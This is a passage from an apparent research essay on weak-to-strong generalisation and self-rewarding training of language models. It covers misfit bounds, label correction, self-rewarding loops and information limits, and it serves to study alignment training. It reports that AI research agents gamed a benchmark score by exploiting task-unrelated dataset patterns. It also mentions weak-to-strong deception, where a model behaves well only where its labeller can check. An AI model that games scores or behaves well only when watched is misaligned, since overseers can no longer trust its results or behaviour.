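where $f_{\text{weak}}$ is the probability the labeller gives to "true" and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the labeller gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "false". At $\alpha=0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target is $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0=0.2$, so training now favours the student's answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training. Early on, the student learns from the labeller what the task is, and later it relies more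 on its own judgement.

With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The rounding rule also assumes that "true" and "false" are equally common. The researchers considered it practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, but alignment training must also handle open-ended ones.

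On the preference task, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to predict the text of all the answers in the dataset, without being shown which ones people had preferred. Also stopping the training at the best moment raised the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required correct labels, which developers wouldn't have on tasks that people can't judge. Some of the text could also have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good answers from the text itself.

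### A bound based on disagreement

In all these experiments, the student has an advantage from the representations of text it learned in pretraining. Some of these may match what the labeller is trying to judge better than the labeller's own representations do. Training on the labels then only has to pick out the relevant ones. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) formalises this idea in a theorem for tasks where the label is a number, such as a quality score.

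Let $t$ be the true scores, $w$ the labeller's scores and $s$ the student's. Measure the distance between any two of them by the average squared difference, $d(f,g)=\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$. The student chooses, from all the scoring functions it can represent, the one closest to $w$. Suppose this set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and suppose that it contains the truth. Then

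$$d(s,t)\;\le\;d(w,t)-d(s,w)$$

Charikar and colleagues call the student's disagreement with the labeller the *misfit*. The student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the misfit. If the labeller's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most $0.20-0.08=0.12$.

To see why, expand the labeller's error around the student:

$$d(w,t)=d(w,s)+d(s,t)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-t)]$$

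The bound follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, the student could move its scores a small step towards the truth and also come closer to the labeller's scores. By convexity, the student can represent the new scores, which are a weighted average of $s$ and $t$. But $s$ is already the closest fit to the labeller that the student can represent, so the term cannot be negative.

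Suppose two answers say the same thing in different words and both deserve a score of 0.6. The labeller, misled by the wording, gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The student represents only their meaning, so it has to give both the same score, and the closest fit to the labels is 0.7. The labeller's mean squared error is $(0.3^2+0.1^2)/2=0.05$, and the misfit, the mean squared gap between the student's scores and the labeller's, is $0.2^2=0.04$. The student's error is $0.1^2=0.01$, which equals the labeller's error minus the misfit. Training has removed the error that depended on wording, but the student still scores both answers 0.1 too high, as the labeller did on average.

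The theorem's conditions are demanding. If the student can represent the labeller's scores exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex. This is true when training adjusts only the student's last linear layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network, although the pattern also appeared in three non-convex cases that Charikar and colleagues simulated. Their theorem does not cover classification, which includes choosing between two answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the bound to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but still assumed a convex set. Without that assumption, they proved a similar result for weighted combinations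 of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

The bound can also fail on real data. On one dataset of molecular properties, subtracting the misfit from the labeller's error gave an upper limit of −0.89 for the student's squared error, which can't be negative. The student's error was 1.39. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for limited data and for a student that can't quite represent the truth. It adds further error terms to the bound, and these must have been large here.

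Developers can measure misfit without correct labels, but a large misfit doesn't always mean a large improvement. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model labelled for the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student had lost. Developers therefore can't tell from the disagreement alone which of the two models is right.

### Correction by similar examples

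The misfit bound doesn't explain why the student can't copy the labeller. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) gave a possible explanation for classification, which depends on which examples the student treats as similar.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, the labeller is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A review that calls a film an incredible waste of time gets the wrong label, while a paraphrase that calls it a horrible waste of time gets the right one. If a student gives similar texts the same label and copies the rule's mistake on the first review, it will also mislabel the second and so disagree with the rule there. When wrongly labelled reviews have enough similar reviews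 with correct labels, the student fits the rule's labels best by ignoring the mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this property of the data *expansion* and use it to derive a limit on the student's error.

For the same reason, a student that treats neighbouring examples alike will usually get an unlabelled example right if most of its neighbours have correct labels. In alignment training, a labeller could therefore decline to judge the hardest cases and leave the student to generalise from easier ones.

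Lang and colleagues tested the account by training a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the student did not improve on the rule. This difference was expected from the theory, because expansion was much weaker among positive reviews and the calculated limit on the student's error was above the rule's error. On reviews the rule had not labelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

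A student won't correct its labeller's mistakes if it can reproduce the labels without treating similar texts alike. A student that only counts words could match every label by relying only on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing more. Correction also fails when the labeller makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar examples. If a labeller always prefers the more confident of two answers, it will mislabel paraphrases of a pair in the same way as the pair itself, so the student has no correctly labelled similar examples to learn from.

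### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters. They trained a weak labeller on only some of the features in a model's internal representation of science questions. The student learned from the labeller's labels but could use all the features. It could therefore reproduce everything the labeller did, including its mistakes, and it hardly improved on the labeller. They then trained the same student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the labeller's error rate, and it became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the weak labeller's labels, the student averaged out the flips but kept the labeller's own mistakes, so it was about as accurate as the labeller had been before the flips.

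In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the labeller's verdict into each question, so the student could read it directly. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

In the language experiments, ordinary students copied their labeller less closely than one might expect, and larger students agreed with its errors less often. Students still copied some of these errors, and copied more the longer they trained. On the preference task, when the gap between labeller and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data.

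For this reason, the results may not apply to human labellers. A language model learns from so much human writing that it may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes, but its pretraining doesn't prepare it to predict a small model's labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may therefore be easier to copy than the small model's errors, which would make their results too optimistic.

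Their second concern about pretraining is that the students had probably already read discussions of many of the tasks. A model more capable than people might have knowledge that appears in no text, and weak labels might not bring it out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a student whose pretraining had included no category labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the pictures, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not depend on the student having seen the task before, at least for images.

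### Agents that searched for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the weak result on preferences that had stood out in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had AI agents look for better training methods. They ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code.

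The labeller was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (about 0.5 billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (about 4 billion), both open models. The agents worked on public data about which of two chat answers is better, and the final test included pairs from datasets that neither model had trained on. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

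A PGR of 0.97 would mean that the weak labels were nearly as useful as correct ones, but there is reason to think the figure is too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set to choose between methods. They also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen, such as exploiting patterns in a dataset that were unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. That removes the known cases, but the agents still had the milder advantage of picking the best of many attempts on the same test.

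Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the methods found on chat data to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods scored roughly half as much. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its labeller on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

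One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat data, uses the student's knowledge to correct the labels it is trained on. Before any training, the researchers' code prompts the student to judge which of two answers is better, using several prompts and showing the answers in both orders, to get a starting probability for each answer. The method then estimates how reliable the labeller is on each kind of pair, using signs such as the labeller's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the student and labeller agree. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the starting probability with this reliability estimate into a new label.

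Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and the labeller prefers B. If the labeller is right on 60% of such pairs, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73$$

and the new label favours A. If the labeller is right on 90% of such pairs, the figure drops to 0.31 and the new label favours B. The student trains on the new labels, its improved predictions help to re-estimate the labeller's reliability, and the cycle runs once more. No correct labels enter at any point after the labeller's own training. The price is that the method has to infer the labeller's reliability partly from the student's opinions, so if both are wrong on the same pairs, it will count their agreement as evidence that the label is right.

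Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but the research report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78.) The researchers attribute this result to the starting probabilities. When the model had to choose between two answers in a single word, its preferences were too weak to correct anything. As the arithmetic above shows, if the student gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the new label always agrees with the labeller, as long as the labeller is right more than half the time. The researchers suspect that better questioning, such as letting the model reason first, would have brought out stronger preferences, but they did not test this.

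The gap on preferences was far easier to close than it looked in 2023, at least for one pair of small models. It is still unknown whether this holds for the models developers deploy, and the only attempt so far found no clear gain. The labeller was also trained on correct labels first, so those labels would have been needed even if the PGR had been 1.

### Using labels only where the student needs them

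A weak labeller can only do harm on questions whose answers the student already knows. The selective weak-to-strong generalisation methods proposed in 2025 therefore use weak labels only where the student seems not to know the answer. For the other questions, they use the student's own answers as labels.

Suppose the labeller is right on 75% of questions of every kind. The student seems able to answer 60% of the questions and is right on 95% of those. Using its answers there and the labeller's on the remaining 40% gives labels that are right $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.75=87\%$ of the time. But if the student is right on only 70% of the questions it seems able to answer, the combined labels are right 72% of the time, which is worse than using the labeller's answers throughout. Using the student's answers improves the labels only when the student is more accurate than the labeller on the questions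 where its answers replace the labeller's.

Burns and colleagues had instead selected labels by the labeller's confidence, keeping only the 5% to 20% with the highest confidence. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A labeller's confidence indicates which labels are likely to be right, but not whether the student needs them.

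It is harder to tell whether a confident student is right about alignment than about arithmetic, where its answers can be checked. A student that is confident about whether an answer is considerate or honest may have different standards from people, and a selective method would then discard the labels that could correct it. Training that gives more weight to the student's judgement also makes it harder to notice *weak-to-strong deception*, in which a student behaves well where the labeller can judge it and badly where it can't.

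### Whether the student has to be more capable

A larger capability gap between student and labeller does not always help the student. In weak-to-strong experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks, but on chess, larger students with the same labeller recovered less of it. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by crossing the gap in steps, with each model labelling for a slightly larger one. The same procedure gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on preferences.

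Size is a poor guide to which model is stronger. Charikar and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network and an eight-layer network. With plenty of pretraining data, the eight-layer network learned the better representation and improved on the two-layer network's labels. With little pretraining data, the two-layer network learned the better representation, and the eight-layer network lost accuracy when it trained on the two-layer network's labels.

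The experiments on kinds of error suggest that a capability gap between student and labeller is neither sufficient nor necessary for the student to improve on the labeller. The student with access to all the features was more capable than its labeller and still gained almost nothing, because it could copy the labeller's mistakes exactly. A student can also average out random errors whether or not it is more capable than the labeller. The same-size runs by Lee and colleagues also showed a gain, though only over the student's earlier answers, not over the labeller's judgement.

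A student can avoid learning its labeller's mistakes if it has better representations, if it has knowledge the labeller lacks, or if the errors in the labels follow no pattern it can learn. A more capable student often has better representations and knowledge the labeller lacks. When a model labels its own answers, the labeller and student start with the same representations and knowledge, and the mistakes in the labels are likely to be easy for the model to learn.

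## What happens when a model trains on its own judgements

In *self-rewarding training*, a model answers prompts, judges its own answers, trains on those judgements and repeats the process. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed this method in 2024, hoped that each round would improve the model's judgement as well as its answers, so the next round would have better labels. But if the model's judgement is biased, each round could also strengthen the bias.

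### One round of the loop

Before the loop begins, the model learns from the human-written answers and evaluation examples described earlier. The dataset contained people's rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so the researchers used a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 70B to generate evaluations and kept those that matched the rankings. Training on the answers and evaluations produces the round 1 model, which has not yet learned from any of its own labels.

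Each later round begins with new prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stays the same throughout. It generates them from eight examples at a time, six from the human data and two generated earlier, and the researchers remove new prompts that are too similar to existing ones. The model in training then answers the prompts and scores its answers as before. Because its scores vary between attempts, it scores each answer three times and the researchers take the average. The researchers then train the model with DPO on the best and worst answers to each prompt, leaving out prompts whose answers all have the same score.

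Adding only the highest-scoring answers to the training data did not help, so the model seems to have needed the contrast with a worse answer.

The loop also relied on an outside judge. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared the latest answers with earlier ones on 253 prompts, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 therefore helped choose which version of the model went on to the next round, though it supplied no preference labels.

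### Answers and judgement over three rounds

Yuan and colleagues measured the model's answers with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 decides whether the model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. They measured the model's judgement separately, by how well it agreed with human rankings.

| Model | Answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, as judged by GPT-4 | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Answer length relative to round 1 |
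|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (human data only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Round 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred round 2's answers to round 1's by 55.5% to 11.7%, and round 3's to round 2's by 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest tied. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, with three of them judging each pair without knowing which model wrote each answer. In these comparisons, the model's advantage over one trained only on human-written answers grew with each round.

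Part of this improvement may come from length, since the answers more than doubled in size and judges tend to favour longer ones. Yuan and colleagues raise this possibility but did not adjust the win rates for it. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and scores on some standard tests fell in both self-labelled rounds. On school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then to 57.7%. The researchers consider such results roughly unchanged and think the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

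Most of the model's skill as a judge came from people. A model trained only on human-written answers ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly, and adding evaluation examples that the researchers had filtered using human rankings raised this to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-labelled training together added another 3 percentage points. The test had only 541 examples, so some of that rise could be chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge.

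### Labels from the model's implied reward

A written score out of 5 is coarse. Once most of a model's answers are good, many will get similar scores, and the resulting pairs will teach the model little. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DICE, which instead uses the reward implicit in the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model.

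DICE starts from a model already trained with one round of DPO on ordinary preference labels. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt. DICE scores each answer by $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model before its latest round of training. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for the next round of DPO.

The exact solution to the training objective shows what this does. If the new labels reflected the implied rewards perfectly, the next model would be

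$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Each round would therefore repeat the previous round's change. In the earlier example, preference training multiplied the odds of answer A against answer B by eight, from 1:2 to 4:1. Another round would move them to 32:1, and the next to 256:1. DICE thus pushes the model further in the direction the original labels set, whether or not that direction was right.

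The implied reward also strongly favours long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each character, set so that chosen and rejected answers were about equally long on average. With their value of 0.023, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another needs an implied reward 23 points higher to be chosen.

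Their second correction, called experience replay, mixes some of the original preference labels into each round's training data so that the model does not forget what it learned from them. A half-and-half mixture worked best over two rounds. The original labels are UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human, so the experiments show a model building on a stronger model's feedback.

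The researchers tested DICE on two open models already trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Further training | Zephyr, rounds 1 and 2 | Llama 3, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original labels | 13.4%, 5.0% | 20.2%, 21.0% |
| The model's written judgements | 15.4%, 14.1% | 20.3%, 21.8% |
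| DICE | 19.0%, 20.7% | 25.1%, 27.6% |

DICE did better than reusing the old labels, but the fair comparison would have been with new human labels for the model's latest answers, which nobody collected. The researchers also chose each method's $\beta$ using AlpacaEval 2 scores, so those scores may be slightly too high for all the trained models.

The length correction mattered much more than replay, at least in Zephyr's first round. Removing the correction lowered the win rate from 19.0% to 15.9%, while removing replay lowered it to 18.9%. Doubling the length penalty made the answers too short and lowered the win rate to 14.9%.

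The implied reward judged the model's own answers fairly well. It agreed with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same labels. But the second round brought much smaller gains than the first, and Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

### Rewarding the likeliest answer

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler loop that is easier to analyse. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so training favours whatever the model already tends to say. The model writes no verdict, and the reward does not account for what earlier preference training changed.

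To find the effect of one round, put this reward into the exact solution, with the current model as the reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Fu and colleagues state their objective with a penalty of strength $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$, which makes the new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power $1+\beta$. Their training loss, however, corresponds to the power $1+1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$ both exponents are 2, so each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

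Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Squaring these gives 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling, the first answer has a probability of 0.69. Two more rounds raise it to 0.84 and then 0.96.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which answer is good. Suppose the model initially gives the good answer with probability 0.6 on 80% of prompts and 0.4 on the rest. Average quality is the mean of this probability across all prompts.

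| Round | Good answer on 80% of prompts | Good answer on the other 20% | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Average quality rises towards 0.80 and stops there, because the model's most likely answer was initially good on 80% of prompts. Further rounds can't change which answer is most likely, since raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. On the other 20% of prompts, the model initially gave the good answer 40% of the time and now almost never does. This is also harder for people to correct later by labelling pairs of the model's own answers, because few pairs on those prompts will contain a good answer.

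In this example, the model's accuracy as a judge also stays at 80% throughout, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured a small rise. Their model writes its judgements, and what it learns from one prompt can affect how it answers other prompts and judges responses to them. The formula leaves out both effects.

### Convergence to the model's own favourite answer

Real training works from a limited number of sampled answers, so it only approximates the exact solution. To measure how much this matters, Fu and colleagues define the *policy condition number*

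$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model finds most likely for prompt $x$. In the example above, the favourite answer starts at 0.6 on every prompt, so $\kappa_0=1/0.6\approx1.67$. After three rounds the condition number is about 1.04, and it can't go below 1. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers has a condition number of about 1,000.

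A high condition number makes a single round unreliable because the favourite answer rarely turns up in the samples. At a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand samples contain it only about once. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if, after training, the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. They prove that for some problems, whatever the self-rewarding method, the share of failures after one round is at least about

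$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors. Halving this limit takes four times as many samples. Since the theorem concerns the hardest problems, a diffuse model may still do well on easier ones.

Their second theorem covers $T$ rounds, each with $n$ samples. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than about

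$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{cn}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely. The starting condition number $\kappa_0$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks with every round. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and that this explains why self-rewarding training works.

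The theorem gives only weak support for that conclusion. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The term that shrinks over successive rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, and going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. A diffuse starting model also makes $c$ small, which weakens the guarantee however many rounds follow.

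The guarantee is almost useless for long answers. If the most likely next word never has a probability above 0.9, a 300-word answer has a probability of at most $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. The bound would then stay above 100% for any realistic number of samples.

The theorem also concerns only the model's own favourite answer, not human preferences. A model that answered every prompt with the same falsehood, and with complete certainty, would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They call the result a safeguard against model collapse, in which a model degrades by training on its own output. But one recognised form of collapse is concentration on too few answers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that without real data in the loop, the model's distribution shrinks to a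 single outcome. The theorem shows a similar narrowing on each prompt, which helps only if the favourite answer is good.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had already analysed a single round of this process. They call it *sharpening*, meaning training that moves a model's probability towards the answers it already rates highest. They also use log-probability as the reward, but always take it from the original model, whereas Fu and colleagues recalculate it after every round.

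If training were exact, this difference would hardly matter. Three rounds of squaring raise the original probabilities to the eighth power. One round of sharpening raises them to the power $1+1/\beta$, which is also 8 at $\beta=1/7$. Repeating the loop therefore leads to the same model as a single round with a weaker penalty. Repetition can still make sampling easier, because the favoured answers appear more often among the model's samples after each round.

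Self-training can't create information that the model lacks, so Huang and colleagues looked for knowledge that the model has but doesn't normally use. Some of this knowledge goes unused because models write one word at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "Yes" and split evenly among three continuations, while 40% begin with "No" and 90% of those continue in the same way. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it will start with "Yes" and produce an answer with a probability of 20%, even though the most likely complete answer starts with "No" and has a probability of 36%. Finding the most likely answer can be very hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, so the model can write many answers, pick out the most likely one and learn to produce it directly.

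To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than choosing the most likely word at each step. For some of the models and tasks, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, which improved performance too. Sharpening helps in such cases because the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*. However, the tasks had known answers, and while the most likely solution to a mathematics problem is often correct, it is less clear that the most likely reply to a distressed user is the most considerate.

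The analysis also depends on policy coverage. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples works only if the original model gives enough probability to the answer it rates highest, which is much the same requirement as a low condition number. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can relax this requirement if the model deliberately explores unusual answers. But exploration only helps the model find answers it rates highly, so if its ratings are wrong, exploration makes it more efficient at finding wrong answers.

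### When the gains stop

Yuan and colleagues trained on self-generated labels only twice and expected the improvement to level off eventually. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of the standard loop for four self-labelled rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts.

| Self-labelled round | Standard loop: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Standard loop: Arena-Hard | With the starting model's weak answers: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | With the starting model's weak answers: Arena-Hard |
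|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 7.7% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 9.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 8.8% | 25.7% | 13.4% |

The standard loop was still improving on AlpacaEval 2 in the fourth round. Its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, but by less than the margin of error, so this run doesn't establish that performance had begun to decline.

Progress may slow because the chosen and rejected answers become closer in quality. Over the four rounds, the difference in quality between them, as scored by a smaller OpenAI model, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. If the two answers are nearly the same, DPO's adjustments to them almost cancel out and the model learns very little.

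To keep the chosen and rejected answers further apart, the researchers also had the starting model answer each prompt. If its worst answer scored below the current model's worst, they used it as the rejected answer. With this change, scores were higher in every round and kept rising in the fourth, as the last two columns of the table show. The full method, which also draws chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead, reached 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 14.6% on Arena-Hard after two rounds.

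The quality of the model's judgements also limited progress. Both the standard loop and the improved version did considerably better when the labels came from a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead of the model itself. A 6-billion-parameter judge gave about the same results as the model's own labels.

In one comparison method, the model learned to imitate its own highest-rated answers, without using the rejected ones. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% at the start to a peak of 9.6% in the second round, then fell to 6.6% in the fourth.

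The longest runs come from mathematics, where researchers can check the model's progress against known answers. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-round training loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. One copy of the model wrote questions and another answered each one several times. The researchers treated the most common answer as correct for training, so the model learned from agreement among its own answers rather than from preferences. Accuracy on 500 test problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. All six methods the researchers ran for 15 rounds showed a similar rise, plateau and decline.

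The model's solutions also became less varied. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The model therefore stopped producing correct answers to many problems it could once solve, so a judge had no correct answer to select for those problems.

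Repeated squaring can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose the model initially gives the good answer with probability 0.9 on 60% of prompts and 0.4 on the other 40%. Average quality starts at 0.70, rises to 0.72 after one round, then falls to 0.67 and 0.62 as it approaches 0.60. After one round, the model has almost nothing left to gain on the first group but keeps getting worse on the second. The mathematics loop may also have had a problem with its labels, because it kept only questions on which about half of the model's answers agreed, and the most common answer is more likely to be wrong on such questions.

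Accurate labels don't always prevent a collapse either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes experiments by Lin in which a model learned to write code and automatic checks decided whether each program worked. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Penalties for moving too far from an earlier model did not prevent the collapse.

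Developers can watch for signs that a loop has run out of new material. After each round of the mathematics loop, the researchers trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how well it predicted the text of the next round. If it predicted the new text almost as well as the old, the new round contained little that was new. In all six methods, this signal appeared one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping when it persisted for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for running all 15 rounds. Developers can measure the signal without knowing the correct answers, so they could also use it in preference training. But it detects repetition, not bad judgement, so it would miss a model that kept finding new ways to flatter its users.

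## What a model's judgement can add to what it already knows

Self-rewarding loops tend to slow down after a few rounds, and some then get worse. This is partly because a loop with no outside help can only rework what the model and its prompts already contain. Information theory gives an exact limit on what a model can learn from labels produced this way.

### The information limit

Let $H$ stand for human preferences, $M$ for the model, $X$ for the prompts and $L$ for the labels that the model computes from them, perhaps with some random sampling. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Then

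$$I(H;L)\le I(H;M,X)$$

The model's labels can't contain more information about human preferences than the model and the prompts already do. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Information Theoretic Co-Training* (McAllester, 2018) uses to study learning without labels.

The proof splits the total information in two ways:

$$I(H;M,X)+I(H;L\mid M,X)\;=\;I(H;L)+I(H;M,X\mid L)$$

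Given the model and the prompts, the labels depend only on random sampling, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows. The same argument applies to a model trained on these labels, to the labels it produces, and so on for any number of rounds.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a case in which the model lacked the information it needed. They created pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was told only to pick the better poem in each pair, and it did no better than guessing. More rounds or more pairs would not have revealed the rule, which a person could have stated in one sentence.

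### What the limit leaves open

Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use what one knows. The clues of a sudoku puzzle determine its solution, so the solution adds no information to the clues, but finding it still takes work. Sharpening likewise gets a model to act on knowledge it has but wasn't using, without teaching it anything new about people.

The limit also doesn't apply once something from outside enters the loop, such as a written principle, a program that runs the model's code or a person who checks a sample. Many published loops have such help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement to include loops that use teacher models, outside verifiers and reward models, as long as they run without continuous human supervision. Even Yuan and colleagues' loop used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. Using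 an outside judge to choose one of eight saved versions of a model adds at most three bits of information about the judge's preferences.

Each human label adds little information. A label with a 73% chance of favouring the better of two answers carries about 0.16 bits about which is better. Picking one principle from a thousand equally plausible ones conveys about 10 bits, which would take at least 60 such labels. This helps explain how the short list of principles in Constitutional AI could replace so many harmlessness labels.

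### The generation-verification gap

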